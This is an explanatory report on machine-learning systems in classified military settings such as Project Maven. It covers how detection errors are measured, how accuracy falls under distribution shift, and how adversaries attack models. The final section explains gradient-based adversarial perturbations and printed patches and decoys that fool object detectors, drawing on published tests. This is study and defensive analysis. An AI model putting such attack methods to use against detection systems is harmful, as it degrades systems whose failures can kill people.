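# How machine-learning systems fail in classified, safety-critical settings, and how they are tested

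## The systems, the secrecy rules and the basic measures of error

Machine learning is a way of making software from examples rather than hand-written rules. To make a program that can tell a tank from a tractor, engineers give it thousands of labelled pictures of both, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The result is called a model. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use models to search satellite imagery, sort reports and, more recently, answer questions and draft text. Much of this work happens in classified settings, meaning networks or programmes where only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see the data, models or results.

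A system is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people. This includes weapons, but also a good deal of software that isn't connected to them. A model that only suggests where an analyst should look is safety-critical if the analyst's findings may lead to a missile strike, or if the model could miss a launcher that is about to fire.

### What runs on the secret networks

Most of what the public knows about these systems concerns one American programme, Project Maven. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) started it in 2017, when its drones filmed far more video than its analysts could watch. The fullest open account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir,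 the main contractor. CSIS distinguishes Maven, the whole programme with its image models, from the Maven Smart System, the platform where soldiers and analysts see the models' results.

The platform's basic function is data fusion, which means putting reports from many sensors onto one map. At US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models scan satellite and drone video and put a yellow box around each possible target. According to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*, the training set contains at least four million human-labelled images, and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. Analysts confirm or reject the labels. A user can then pick a target, compare the available aircraft or missiles by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result, all on the same screen.

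Automatic target recognition software does the finding in this chain. It assigns an object in a sensor's view to a class such as "warship" or "tank". The same models also sort intelligence that isn't used for strikes, by counting vehicles, flagging changes and picking out the few images worth an analyst's attention. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's pictures.

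*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a Pentagon official's count of over 100,000 users in September 2026, up from about 50,000 in January, and another official's statement that the system helped strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. CSIS cites an exercise series in which about 20 people matched the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. These figures measure speed, volume and staffing, not error rates. CSIS also writes that the platform can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rate to support the claim.

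Maven is one of the Pentagon's many uses of AI. The Pentagon counted 378 AI "use cases", or specific jobs that AI does, as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The count covers the whole department, not just its secret networks. The cases GAO examined include automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which is software that carries out a chain of steps towards a goal with little supervision.

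Commercial language models are the newest of these systems. Companies train them on web pages, books and code to produce text in reply to almost any request. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude onto classified networks. According to CSIS, such models in the Maven Smart System work on documents that users upload and power assistants that draw on an organisation's own data. A former Maven technology chief said that they can also look for patterns across thousands of image detections. In early 2026 Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use", and the Pentagon began replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, as saying that the move was about 90% complete in September. Maven had switched months earlier, and its users were by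 then trying OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok.

The replacements came from a set of agreements dated 1 May 2026. The War Department's official announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, names eight companies: SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some accounts give seven because Oracle joined a few hours after the first version came out that morning, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

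The department has eight suppliers, but not necessarily eight language models in use. Some of the firms were still settling their contracts, according to Breaking Defense, and Michael described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reported that it was not yet clear how the department would use the new tools. The announcement's figure of 1.3 million users, often cited in connection with the deals, is for GenAI.mil, a separate platform for unclassified work.

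### Levels, compartments and isolated networks

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sorts American secrets into three levels by the harm that a leak could reasonably cause. Confidential means damage to national security, Secret means serious damage, and Top Secret means exceptionally grave damage. Officials may classify weapons systems, intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems, among other things. They may also classify a collection of harmless items if the collection reveals something that no single item does. This rule could easily apply to a training set or a list of a model's mistakes.

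A detector's miss rate against a certain kind of camouflage plausibly counts as a vulnerability, since an enemy who learned the figure would know which camouflage to use. The same order forbids officials to classify information to hide inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment. A bad test result can therefore be both properly secret and embarrassing, and an outsider cannot tell whether it was withheld for security or to avoid embarrassment.

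Officials also choose the wrong classification level. The order tells them to choose the lower level when in doubt. But *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a Pentagon memo of October 2026 that blames incorrect classifications for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". An Air Force notice from August 2026 complained of high error rates and frequent over-classification. The proposed remedy is a pilot in which AI tools help assign classifications.

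To see classified information, a person with a clearance must generally also show eligibility to the agency, sign a nondisclosure agreement and need to know that particular information, according to the IT Law Wiki. Some classified information is further divided into compartments, which even cleared people cannot see unless they have been admitted. *Controlled Access Programs of the Intelligence Community* (2022), a briefing written for Congress, describes a compartment as a control system within a classification level, not a fourth level, so two colleagues with identical Top Secret clearances may be unable to discuss their work. The Pentagon's counterpart is the special access programme, and the Congressional Research Service's *Rules and Statutes Relevant to Safeguarding Classified Materials* notes that both kinds of material carry extra safeguards.

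Classified data also sits on its own networks, cut off from the public internet. The Pentagon grades these networks by "Impact Level". Level 6 covers information up to Secret, and Level 7, a semi-official label, covers the most highly classified systems. A vendor cannot serve such a network from its ordinary cloud, so someone has to install the model inside it, and users' questions and the model's answers stay there too. Harper quotes James Mazol, a senior research official, as saying that the department cannot train a model on classified data with computing power from commercial data centres. That limits how far anyone can adapt a commercial model to the material it will process in service.

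### Who can check a secret system

Strictly speaking, an audit is a check of a system's outputs, records and test results by someone other than its builders and operators, who know it best.

| Party | What it normally sees | What it normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Outputs and scores on its own missions | Training data, full test results, other units' errors |
| Developer | Code, training method, its own tests | Behaviour on the secret network, unless its staff hold clearances and the customer shares the data |
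| Official tester | Test data and results for systems in its remit | Systems outside that remit, and compartments closed to it |
| Inspector general (a department's internal watchdog) | Records and witnesses, once it opens an inquiry | Daily operation |
| Legislature | Budgets, reports and briefings, with most detail going to a few committees | Raw outputs and test data, unless it asks and the department agrees |
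| Public | Announcements, unclassified reports, court filings, leaks | Nearly everything else |

Congress's position is weaker than its formal powers suggest. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Congress's in-house research staff, its arrangements for classified information rest on chamber and committee rules, custom, and informal agreements between legislators and officials. A 2017 law requires 30 days' notice to Congress before a new special access programme is created. President Trump objected to that requirement when he signed the law (Congressional Research Service, *The Protection of Classified Information*, 2022).

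In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the defence secretary about the May agreements, asking for the contract language, the internal tests that compare different companies' models, and the department's process for checking AI-generated targeting information (Warren, 2026). She wrote that neither Congress nor the public had received any meaningful detail on testing and safeguards. Warren is a critic of the administration and the letter gives only her side, but these are basic questions for a senator to need to ask two months after the agreements.

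The public has had less information since then. The office that runs the Maven Smart System became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026. Vincent (2026) found, in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, that the office's redesigned website named only two officials and that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directed the Maven platform.

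### How testers score a detector

Developers test a model on examples held back from training, called the test set, because the model may have memorised the examples it learned from. They compare its answers with the ground truth, the correct answer for each case. In military imagery the ground truth is usually an analyst's label on a picture, so the test can be no more reliable than the labels.

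A detector gives each thing it picks out a confidence score, say between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm when the score passes a chosen threshold. Suppose a detector searches 10,000 image tiles for mobile missile launchers, and 100 of the tiles contain one.

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 (true positives) | 90 (false positives) | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 (false negatives) | 9,810 (true negatives) | 9,830 |
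| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of alarms that are right, here 80 out of 170, or 47%. Recall is the share of real launchers that the detector finds, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Accuracy is the share of all tiles that the detector gets right, here 98.9%. For rare targets, accuracy on its own is close to useless, because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.0% on the same tiles.

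Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. With a stricter threshold, the same detector might raise 75 alarms, 60 of them correct, which increases precision to 80% but lowers recall to 60%. The better setting depends on the job. An analyst with time to check every alarm can tolerate false positives and will want high recall. Precision matters more when a strike follows within minutes, because a false positive could kill civilians.

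Precision also depends on how common the target is, which is a fact about the place and not about the model. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the share of empty tiles that set off an alarm, and *p* for the share of tiles that contain a launcher. Then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In the table, *r* is 0.8, *f* is about 0.009 and *p* is 0.01. In a region with one launcher per 1,000 tiles, the same detector's precision would fall from 47% to about 8%, with more than eleven false alarms for each launcher found. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader also knows what share of the tiles contained launchers.

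The operator has no such table and sees only a box on the screen, perhaps with a score. The operator therefore depends on calibration, the match between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. About nine in ten boxes scored 0.9 should contain a real target. If only six in ten do, the operator decides using a score that is too high.

Language models fit this scheme badly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) contrasts the narrow systems that the Pentagon has fielded for years, which do one task and stay fixed, with generative models, which do many tasks and keep changing. A model summarizing forty intercepted messages can report thirty-nine correctly and make up the content of the fortieth. A tester has to define errors separately for each task and measure them again when the vendor ships a new version.

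### Where an error starts

Precision and recall describe one kind of error, a wrong model output, as when the detector puts a yellow box around a bus or a language model reports a meeting that never took place. The second kind is a wrong input record. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a clinic, every model and person using that entry may handle it correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. The third is a wrong human decision based on either, as when an officer approves a target without noticing that the picture and the record disagree. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials who blame the February 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on stale information and the people who missed it. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, calls AI's role in the strike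 unclear.

The three failures need different fixes. Retraining a detector doesn't update a stale database, and neither retraining nor updating gives more time to an approver who has forty seconds per target. One failure can also cause another, particularly on a platform built for data fusion. If an analyst confirms a false detection, it can enter the files as a record, which the next user sees as established fact with no confidence score. To trace the cause afterwards, an investigator needs the image the model received, the model's output and score, the record as it stood that day, and whatever the approving officer had on the screen.

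## How accuracy falls when conditions change

A test score measures a model's performance on one dataset. A detector that found 80% of missile launchers in a test on desert images may find far fewer in images of forest or from a different satellite, even though its software is unchanged. Engineers call the cause distribution shift, meaning that the data a model receives in use differs from the data used to train and test it.

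The joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) gives the probability of each combination of an input *x*, such as an image tile, and its correct label *y*. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between training and use. Since P(*x*, *y*) equals both P(*x*)P(*y*|*x*) and P(*y*)P(*x*|*y*), the difference can come from a change in the inputs, in how common each class is, or in what a label means.

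A change in inputs alters P(*x*). A picture of a tank may look different, for example, but it still shows a tank. The US Army made such a change on purpose in 2021, in an exercise called Scarlet Dragon. According to Defense One's *How Well Can AI Pick Targets From Satellite Photos?*, it applied the software behind Project Maven, which had worked on drone video, to satellite images. Other input changes are hard to notice. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, lists dirt on a sensor, slow changes in the landscape and even an update to the sensor's own software. According to the same chapter, a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will not be accurate in the cold.

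P(*y*) changes when classes become more or less common, even if each class still looks the same. An army might park its launchers in rows during peacetime, when analysts collect most of their pictures, and scatter them across a province in wartime.

When a label changes its meaning, P(*y*|*x*) changes, so the same picture now calls for a different answer. Suppose a model learns "enemy tank" from exercises in which every Soviet-designed T-72 plays the enemy. It then goes to Ukraine, where both armies drive T-72s. The pictures may be as sharp and familiar as ever, and many of the labels will be wrong. (Records can go out of date in the same way, as the target record at Minab reportedly did.)

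### Rare targets

Precision falls as targets become rarer, so a test set with many targets can overstate how precise a detector will be in use. Suppose a detector flags 95% of targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects. Its developers test it on a set in which half the objects are targets, because only a handful of targets would give a poor estimate of recall. A unit then uses it in a region where one object in 1,000 is a target. The table shows 100,000 objects in each setting.

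| | Test set, half targets | Field, one target per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 50,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,998 |
| Precision | 97.9% | 4.5% |
| Accuracy | 96.5% | 98.0% |

The detector makes each kind of error at the same rate in both columns, but in the field about 21 of every 22 alarms are false. Accuracy still rises because most objects in the field are non-targets, which the detector classifies slightly more accurately than targets.

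To get precision back to 97.9% in the field, the developers would have to cut the false alarms from 1,998 to two, or from 2% of non-targets to 0.002%. Even for half the alarms to be correct, they would have to cut the false-alarm rate about twentyfold. They could instead raise the alarm threshold, but that would also lose some of the 95 real targets.

Models that search satellite images can raise many false alarms because the objects they look for fill so little of each image. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) in 2025, told The Cipher Brief that an object the agency must identify takes up about two hundredths of one percent of the field of view. In an image of a million pixels, that is 200 pixels, or a square about 14 pixels wide. NGA runs Maven's image models, and Whitworth spoke elsewhere of "millions of detects" a day. At a precision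 of 98%, a million detections a day would include 20,000 false ones.

### Learning the ground instead of the vehicle

Training adjusts a model to use whatever predicts the label, and an ordinary label such as "tank" doesn't mark which pixels belong to the vehicle. If every tank in the training pictures stood on mud and every truck on asphalt, the ground would predict the label as well as the vehicle does. A model that relied on the ground would pass a test on pictures from the same collection, which have the same mud and asphalt, but it would label a tank on asphalt as a truck.

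For years, researchers have tested radar recognition models on MSTAR, a public set of synthetic aperture radar images, which are made from microwave echoes. The set shows ten classes of vehicle, including the T-72. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the usual split, with 3,671 training images taken by a radar looking down at 17° below the horizontal and 3,203 test images taken at 15°. Modern networks score close to 99% on this test, where the viewing angle differs from training by two degrees.

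Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, removed the vehicle from MSTAR images by blanking out the central 96 by 96 pixels. The network still named the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A high MSTAR score is therefore poor evidence that a model recognises vehicles, although this result doesn't prove that a network given the whole image relies on the background to the same degree. When the scenes in the test images differed from those in training, the background lowered the score instead of raising it.

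Shaya then kept the amount of training data fixed and changed the angles it came from. Accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle, falling from 57% at 15° to 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. An aircraft that has to fly higher or keep farther away than planned could easily produce gaps of that size.

Another of Shaya's results matters more for military use. In some tests, most vehicle classes had training images at the test angle and a few did not. At a 45° gap, the network recognised the classes without those images only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no class had images at that angle. The network probably learned to associate the steep view with the classes it had seen from there, and so tended to mistake other vehicles for them. Armed forces can photograph their own vehicles from every side but have to use whatever pictures of enemy vehicles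 they can get. Adding pictures of their own vehicles from angles they lack for enemy vehicles could therefore make recognition of enemy vehicles worse.

Checking how developers divided their data can catch some of these problems before a system is fielded. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, recommend that assessors review the split between training and test data for bias by time or place. The problem usually comes from splitting the data at random, which can put one of two nearly identical frames from the same flight in the training data and the other in the test data. Shaya recommends publishing any accuracy figure alongside the score with the vehicle removed, the score with the background removed and the angle gap.

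### From simulated vehicles to real ones

When real images are scarce, developers can build a computer model of the vehicle, simulate how radar waves bounce off it and train on the simulated images. But a simulator simplifies the physics and the surroundings, so going from simulated to measured images is itself a distribution shift. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), models trained this way generalise poorly to real measurements.

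The US Air Force Research Laboratory published SAMPLE to study the gap between simulated and real radar images. The dataset pairs real images of ten vehicle types with simulated versions of the same views. It has 1,345 pairs, according to *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024). SAMPLE makes the problem look easier than it is. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the laboratory simulated the same individual vehicles that the radar had imaged, using detailed computer models of them. The laboratory also shifted the real images so that each vehicle sat exactly where it did in the simulated one, which is impossible for a vehicle that has no real image. The views in both the training and test data also span only 70° of the full circle around each vehicle.

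Simulators are getting better. The 2026 study trained on images from a simulator called Salsa, using a method meant to help models carry over to real data, and reported state-of-the-art results on the real MSTAR images. This is good evidence that simulated images can replace real ones in training for ten well-documented vehicles. A new foreign launcher would be harder to simulate, because the modellers would have to guess at parts of it from a few photographs.

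### Other places and later years

Satellite photographs allow a similar test across time and geography. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for distribution shift, includes a task where models sort images of buildings and land into 62 uses, such as "shopping mall" or "road bridge". The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013. Researchers test each model on 11,327 other images from the same years and on 22,108 from 2016 to 2018. They report average accuracy and accuracy in whichever of five world regions the model is least accurate.

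In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), models generally performed worst on images from Africa. Only Oceania had fewer training images, yet the models did better there, so a shortage of images can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps towns in Oceania look more like those in regions with more training images. A unit about to use such a model in Africa would learn little from its average accuracy worldwide.

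Five regions are still very coarse. *OT on the Map* (2026) instead compares 25 countries or regions, using 152,196 of these images. It uses only images from 2016 and 2017 so that differences between places aren't confused with differences over time. "OT" stands for optimal transport, which measures how far apart two collections are by the least total change needed to turn one into the other. A measure like this could warn planners that a country's images differ greatly from the training data, but they would still need labelled local images to find out how many errors the model makes there.

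Computer networks change faster than landscapes. In *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, a report for the US Air Force, Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND studied two tasks: detecting network intruders and identifying malicious software. They found distribution shift in the standard datasets for both, and that the data's age mattered as well as its quality.

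RAND's main recommendation is to cut a dataset into segments to estimate how quickly a model's performance declines. For example, an operator might train a model on January's data and test it on data from each later month. If recall starts at 95%, falls by two percentage points a month and must stay above 85%, the model will need complete retraining after five months. This assumes a steady decline, but a new family of malicious software could push recall below 85% in a day.

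The study also recommends standard statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For a single measurement, like the length of network connections, the test compares the shares of old and new values that fall below each possible cut-off and reports the largest gap between the two. A large gap shows that the inputs have changed, but not whether the model's answers have become worse.

RAND concludes that if only recent examples are useful, there are fewer to train on, which limits how good the model can be in the first place.

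### The 2021 Air Force test and Maven's scores

Public results from military systems are few and much less detailed. The best known is an Air Force test from 2021, which Defense One reported under the headline *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, said an experimental target-recognition program had worked well on data from a sensor that searched for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The Air Force then gave it data from a different sensor, which searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", while its stated confidence was 90%.

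The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so it is unclear which change lowered the accuracy. In the quoted remarks, Simpson didn't say how many images the test used or whether 25% meant precision, recall or something else. He was describing a test, although a 2026 article in Air Force Times says the program failed "in real conditions". He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on the technology.

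In Maven's first trial, in the Middle East in 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building in video from a small drone about 60% of the time. A little over a week and several updates later, the figure was around 80%, according to a news report reposted by the blog Deep Blue Horizon (2017). *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that the software's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Special operators there at first found it useless and disconnected it. Later, during a live raid, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed.

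In the most widely quoted figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the training data was weighted towards deserts and that the success rate dropped in other terrain. According to Air Force Times, the success rate fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

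The 60% figure for 2024 doesn't show that Maven had lost the gains of 2017, because by 2024 its models were also searching satellite images, over different ground and perhaps for different objects. The comparison with analysts is also incomplete, because the accounts give no score for analysts in bad weather. Analysts also see less through snow or fog, though they may be more likely than the models to notice when they can't see.

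These figures are now more than two years old, and later official statements mostly concern speed. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that the models' processing delay had improved by 80% in a year, and that the best measure of a year's progress was the models' speed. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says that Maven can tell an object from a non-object "with high accuracy". GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's finding that the Maven Smart System went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after language models were added. None of these sources gives an error rate. Maven's detectors may well have improved a great deal since 2024, but this can't be confirmed from the published numbers.

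### Confidence scores after a shift

Simpson was more worried by the program's 90% confidence than by its 25% accuracy. An operator can work with a weak detector if its scores drop when it is out of its depth. The standard way to measure the mismatch is expected calibration error. A tester sorts the model's answers into bins by confidence score, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

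ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |*a*ᵦ − *c*ᵦ|.

Here *N* is the total number of answers, *n*ᵦ the number in bin *b*, *a*ᵦ the share of those that were right and *c*ᵦ their average confidence. The sum runs over all the bins, and a score of zero is perfect.

Suppose a detector draws 1,000 boxes in its original terrain. It scores 600 at 0.9, of which 540 are right, and the other 400 at 0.6, of which 240 are right, so its expected calibration error is zero. In new terrain it gives the same scores, but only 360 of the first group (60%) and 160 of the second (40%) are right. The error is now 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.26. If Simpson's 90% was the program's average confidence, its expected calibration error was at least 0.65.

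A classifier's confidence scores can stay high on unfamiliar inputs because training ties the scores to the correct answer only on the training examples. An ordinary classifier has to divide its confidence among the classes it knows, and an unfamiliar object may share more features with a missile than with any other class. More generally, the National Academies state that models cannot robustly detect when an input lies outside the data they learned from.

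A change in how common targets are can ruin a detector's calibration even when every image resembles those in the test set. If a detector is perfectly calibrated on a test set where half the objects are targets, the odds that a box scored 0.9 contains a target are 9 to 1. Where only one object in 1,000 is a target, those odds shrink by a factor of 999, to 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%.

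If targets are rarer or more common in the field than in the training data, developers can correct the detector's estimates without retraining it. They multiply the estimated odds that an object is a target by the new ratio of targets to non-targets and divide by the old one. But they need to know the new ratio, and commanders often use the detector to find out how many targets there are, such as hidden launchers in a province. The correction also fails if the launchers look different from those in the training data.

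A detector can have a low expected calibration error and still be useless. If a model gave every object a score of 0.001 in a region with one target per 1,000 objects, its calibration error would be zero, but it would find no targets. The measure usually covers only the boxes a detector draws, so a launcher it never boxed doesn't affect the result. Testers also need ground truth from the new conditions to calculate the error.

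### Bigger models, retraining and more sensors

Small models and thin data partly explain these weaknesses, but deeper models also lose accuracy when conditions change. In *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022), researchers tested how well networks found people in drone images, then added falling snow to the images. A simple network's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 58.2%, while that of ResNet, a deeper network, fell from 94.3% to 89.7%. ResNet was still the better choice in snow, but its error rate rose from 5.7% to 10.3%, a larger proportional increase than the simple network's.

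*Accuracy on the Line* found a strong correlation between models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on shifted data, so models that do better on ordinary tests tend to do better on shifted data too. A buyer can use that correlation to choose between two models, but can't infer from it how accurate the better one will be on shifted data, because models can improve on both kinds of data while a wide gap remains between the two scores.

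Radar researchers now place their hopes in foundation models, large networks that developers first train on a big, varied collection of images and then adapt to a particular job. Shaya tested one called SARATR-X. With the vehicle removed from the images, it scored four to six points higher than the ordinary network, which means it relied more on the background. It also did not solve the problem of a change of scene. A successor, *SARATR-X-v2* (2026), held up under one common disturbance, the grainy noise typical of radar, and its developers tested it on twelve benchmarks. They write that they have not yet shown it to be robust to changes in sensor or resolution, or to changes over time, and that they addressed calibration only indirectly. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) still lists unseen imaging conditions and different sensors among the things a good system should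 be able to handle.

Retraining has the better military record. In 2017, it raised Maven's accuracy from about 60% to 80% in little more than a week. Whitworth said in 2025 that an NGA system called GAMBLER lets units in the field train a model for a specific need in hours or days instead of months. Retraining may be all a unit needs if it has plenty of labelled local images.

A military often won't have labeled images from the place where it is fighting. On the first night of a war in a new country, conditions differ most from the training data and local examples are fewest, and somebody still has to label the images correctly. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times, in an article carried by Air Force Times, that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. By then there had been years of war in which to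 collect pictures of them. His figure is a manufacturer's estimate, not a test result, but he sells such drones and has little reason to understate their performance.

NGA also hopes to improve accuracy by combining sources. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that several overlapping sources should point to the same identification before anyone treats it as certain. In the earlier example of 100,000 objects, adding a second detector with the same 95% and 2% rates, and counting only objects that both detectors flag, would leave about 90 true alarms and 40 false ones if the detectors' mistakes are independent. Precision would rise from 4.5% to 69%.

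Failures may not be independent, though. Cloud that blocks a camera's view usually leaves radar working, so those two sensors fail separately in bad weather. But two models trained to recognize a launcher from the same few sightings are more likely to miss it together, and both could mistake a fuel truck of about the same size and shape for a launcher.

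## How an adversary makes a model fail

Snow, a new sensor or an unfamiliar town can lower a model's accuracy by accident, but an adversary can also lower it on purpose. While the model is in use, the adversary can give it adversarial inputs, which are altered so that the model gets them wrong. The adversary can also corrupt the data a model learns from so that it later misbehaves, which is called data poisoning.

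### Why small changes are enough

Training lowers a model's loss, a measure of how far its answers are from the correct labels. An attacker leaves the model alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. For an image *x* with label *y*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that achieves

max *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*), subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *f* is the model, *L* is the loss, ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change and *ε* is the largest size allowed. The limit is usually meant to keep the change too small for a person to notice. With a copy of the model, an attacker can calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, change the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and repeat. The attacker doesn't need ground truth. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used the model's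 own predictions on the unaltered image as *y*.

Small changes are enough to make a model fail because an image contains so many numbers. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 brightness values. Suppose a simple model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get the log-odds that the picture shows a tank. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. An attacker moves each value by 4/255, which is hard to see, always in the direction that lowers the total. Together, the changes lower the total by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4, which is enough to cut the estimated probability of a tank from 80% to 27%.

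Random noise of the same size would typically move the total by only 0.006, because the ups and downs mostly cancel out. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but many behave roughly like one for changes this small. A detector can therefore do well on grainy images and still fail on an image that an attacker has altered by the same amount.

### Patches, camouflage and decoys

A digital attack changes exact pixel values, so it requires access to the image file. Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at RAND, point out that an intruder inside a military network could do far more harm in other ways. They suggest one realistic exception, in which one organisation collects images, another processes them, and an intruder alters the files in transit.

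A physical attack changes the scene in front of the sensor. The attacker might fix a printed pattern to a vehicle (an adversarial patch), paint the vehicle to match its surroundings, or set out decoys that look like real targets. *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (DefenseScoop, 2024) reports that Matt Turek, a senior official at the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), described a sticker that could make a model miss a tank or label it a school bus.

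A printed patch has to work at many distances and angles, in changing light, and in whatever colours the printer can produce. In the Californian desert, Hartnett and colleagues tested patches designed to cause false detections and draw a detector away from real vehicles. They fixed patches four feet square to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route, and filmed from a drone, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres).

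The same patches had worked well when added to images digitally. On one set of drone images, they lowered a detector's mean average precision (a score that combines precision and recall over many thresholds) from 0.71 to 0.14, and a larger patch lowered it to 0.02. Random patterns of the same sizes left it at 0.71. In the desert, the researchers found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

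Scale is a better explanation than printing, which was probably not at fault because the patches did cause false detections in close-up photographs. In a digital check on one image, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect completely. The researchers concluded that the real-world threat may be overstated, but said that they had tested few of the possible conditions and that none of their detectors was state of the art.

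Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, got a different result at lower heights. They covered much of a car's roof with a printed patch and filmed it from a building about 40 metres up. The detector's average confidence that an object was present fell to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In footage from a drone at 60 metres, the results varied more, with confidence falling to 21% of normal in one test and 75% in another.

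Those percentages don't measure how many cars the detector missed. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, cutting the score to 20% of its normal value hides the car, but cutting it to 75% leaves it at about 0.68, above the threshold. Woo and Lee also had complete knowledge of the detector, an older model called YOLOv3. Some of the effect may have come from covering the roof with any pattern at all. In their digital tests, a random pattern on the roof cut mean average precision from 56% to 20%, and the optimised pattern cut it to 6%.

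Computer simulation did not reliably predict which design would work better outdoors. In the digital tests, strips of pattern laid around the car lowered confidence by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. Outdoors, the strips lowered confidence by 57% for one car and 25% for another, and did worse than the roof patch. The earlier *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) also reported success with printed patches and called them a realistic threat, but found that their effect depended on lighting, weather, season and distance.

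Together, these tests suggest that patches threaten low-flying drones more than satellites. In a satellite image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, a patch four feet wide is about four pixels across, too small to carry a detailed pattern. Hartnett and colleagues designed one of their digital patches to be 160 pixels wide. A printed version would have to measure 48 metres on each side to fill as many pixels in such an image.

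Radar is even harder to attack this way, because ink barely affects microwaves. An attacker would have to change how the vehicle reflects them, for instance with metal corner reflectors. According to *SAIPAS* (2025), researchers had tested such attacks on radar recognition only in simulation, although many papers call them "physical".

An attacker also has simpler options. A tarpaulin or a shed hides a launcher from both people and models, and an inflatable decoy can fool both. An adversarial patch is worth the effort mainly if the vehicle has to stay in the open, or if the attacker wants a human to see nothing wrong.

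### Adversarial training and certified defences

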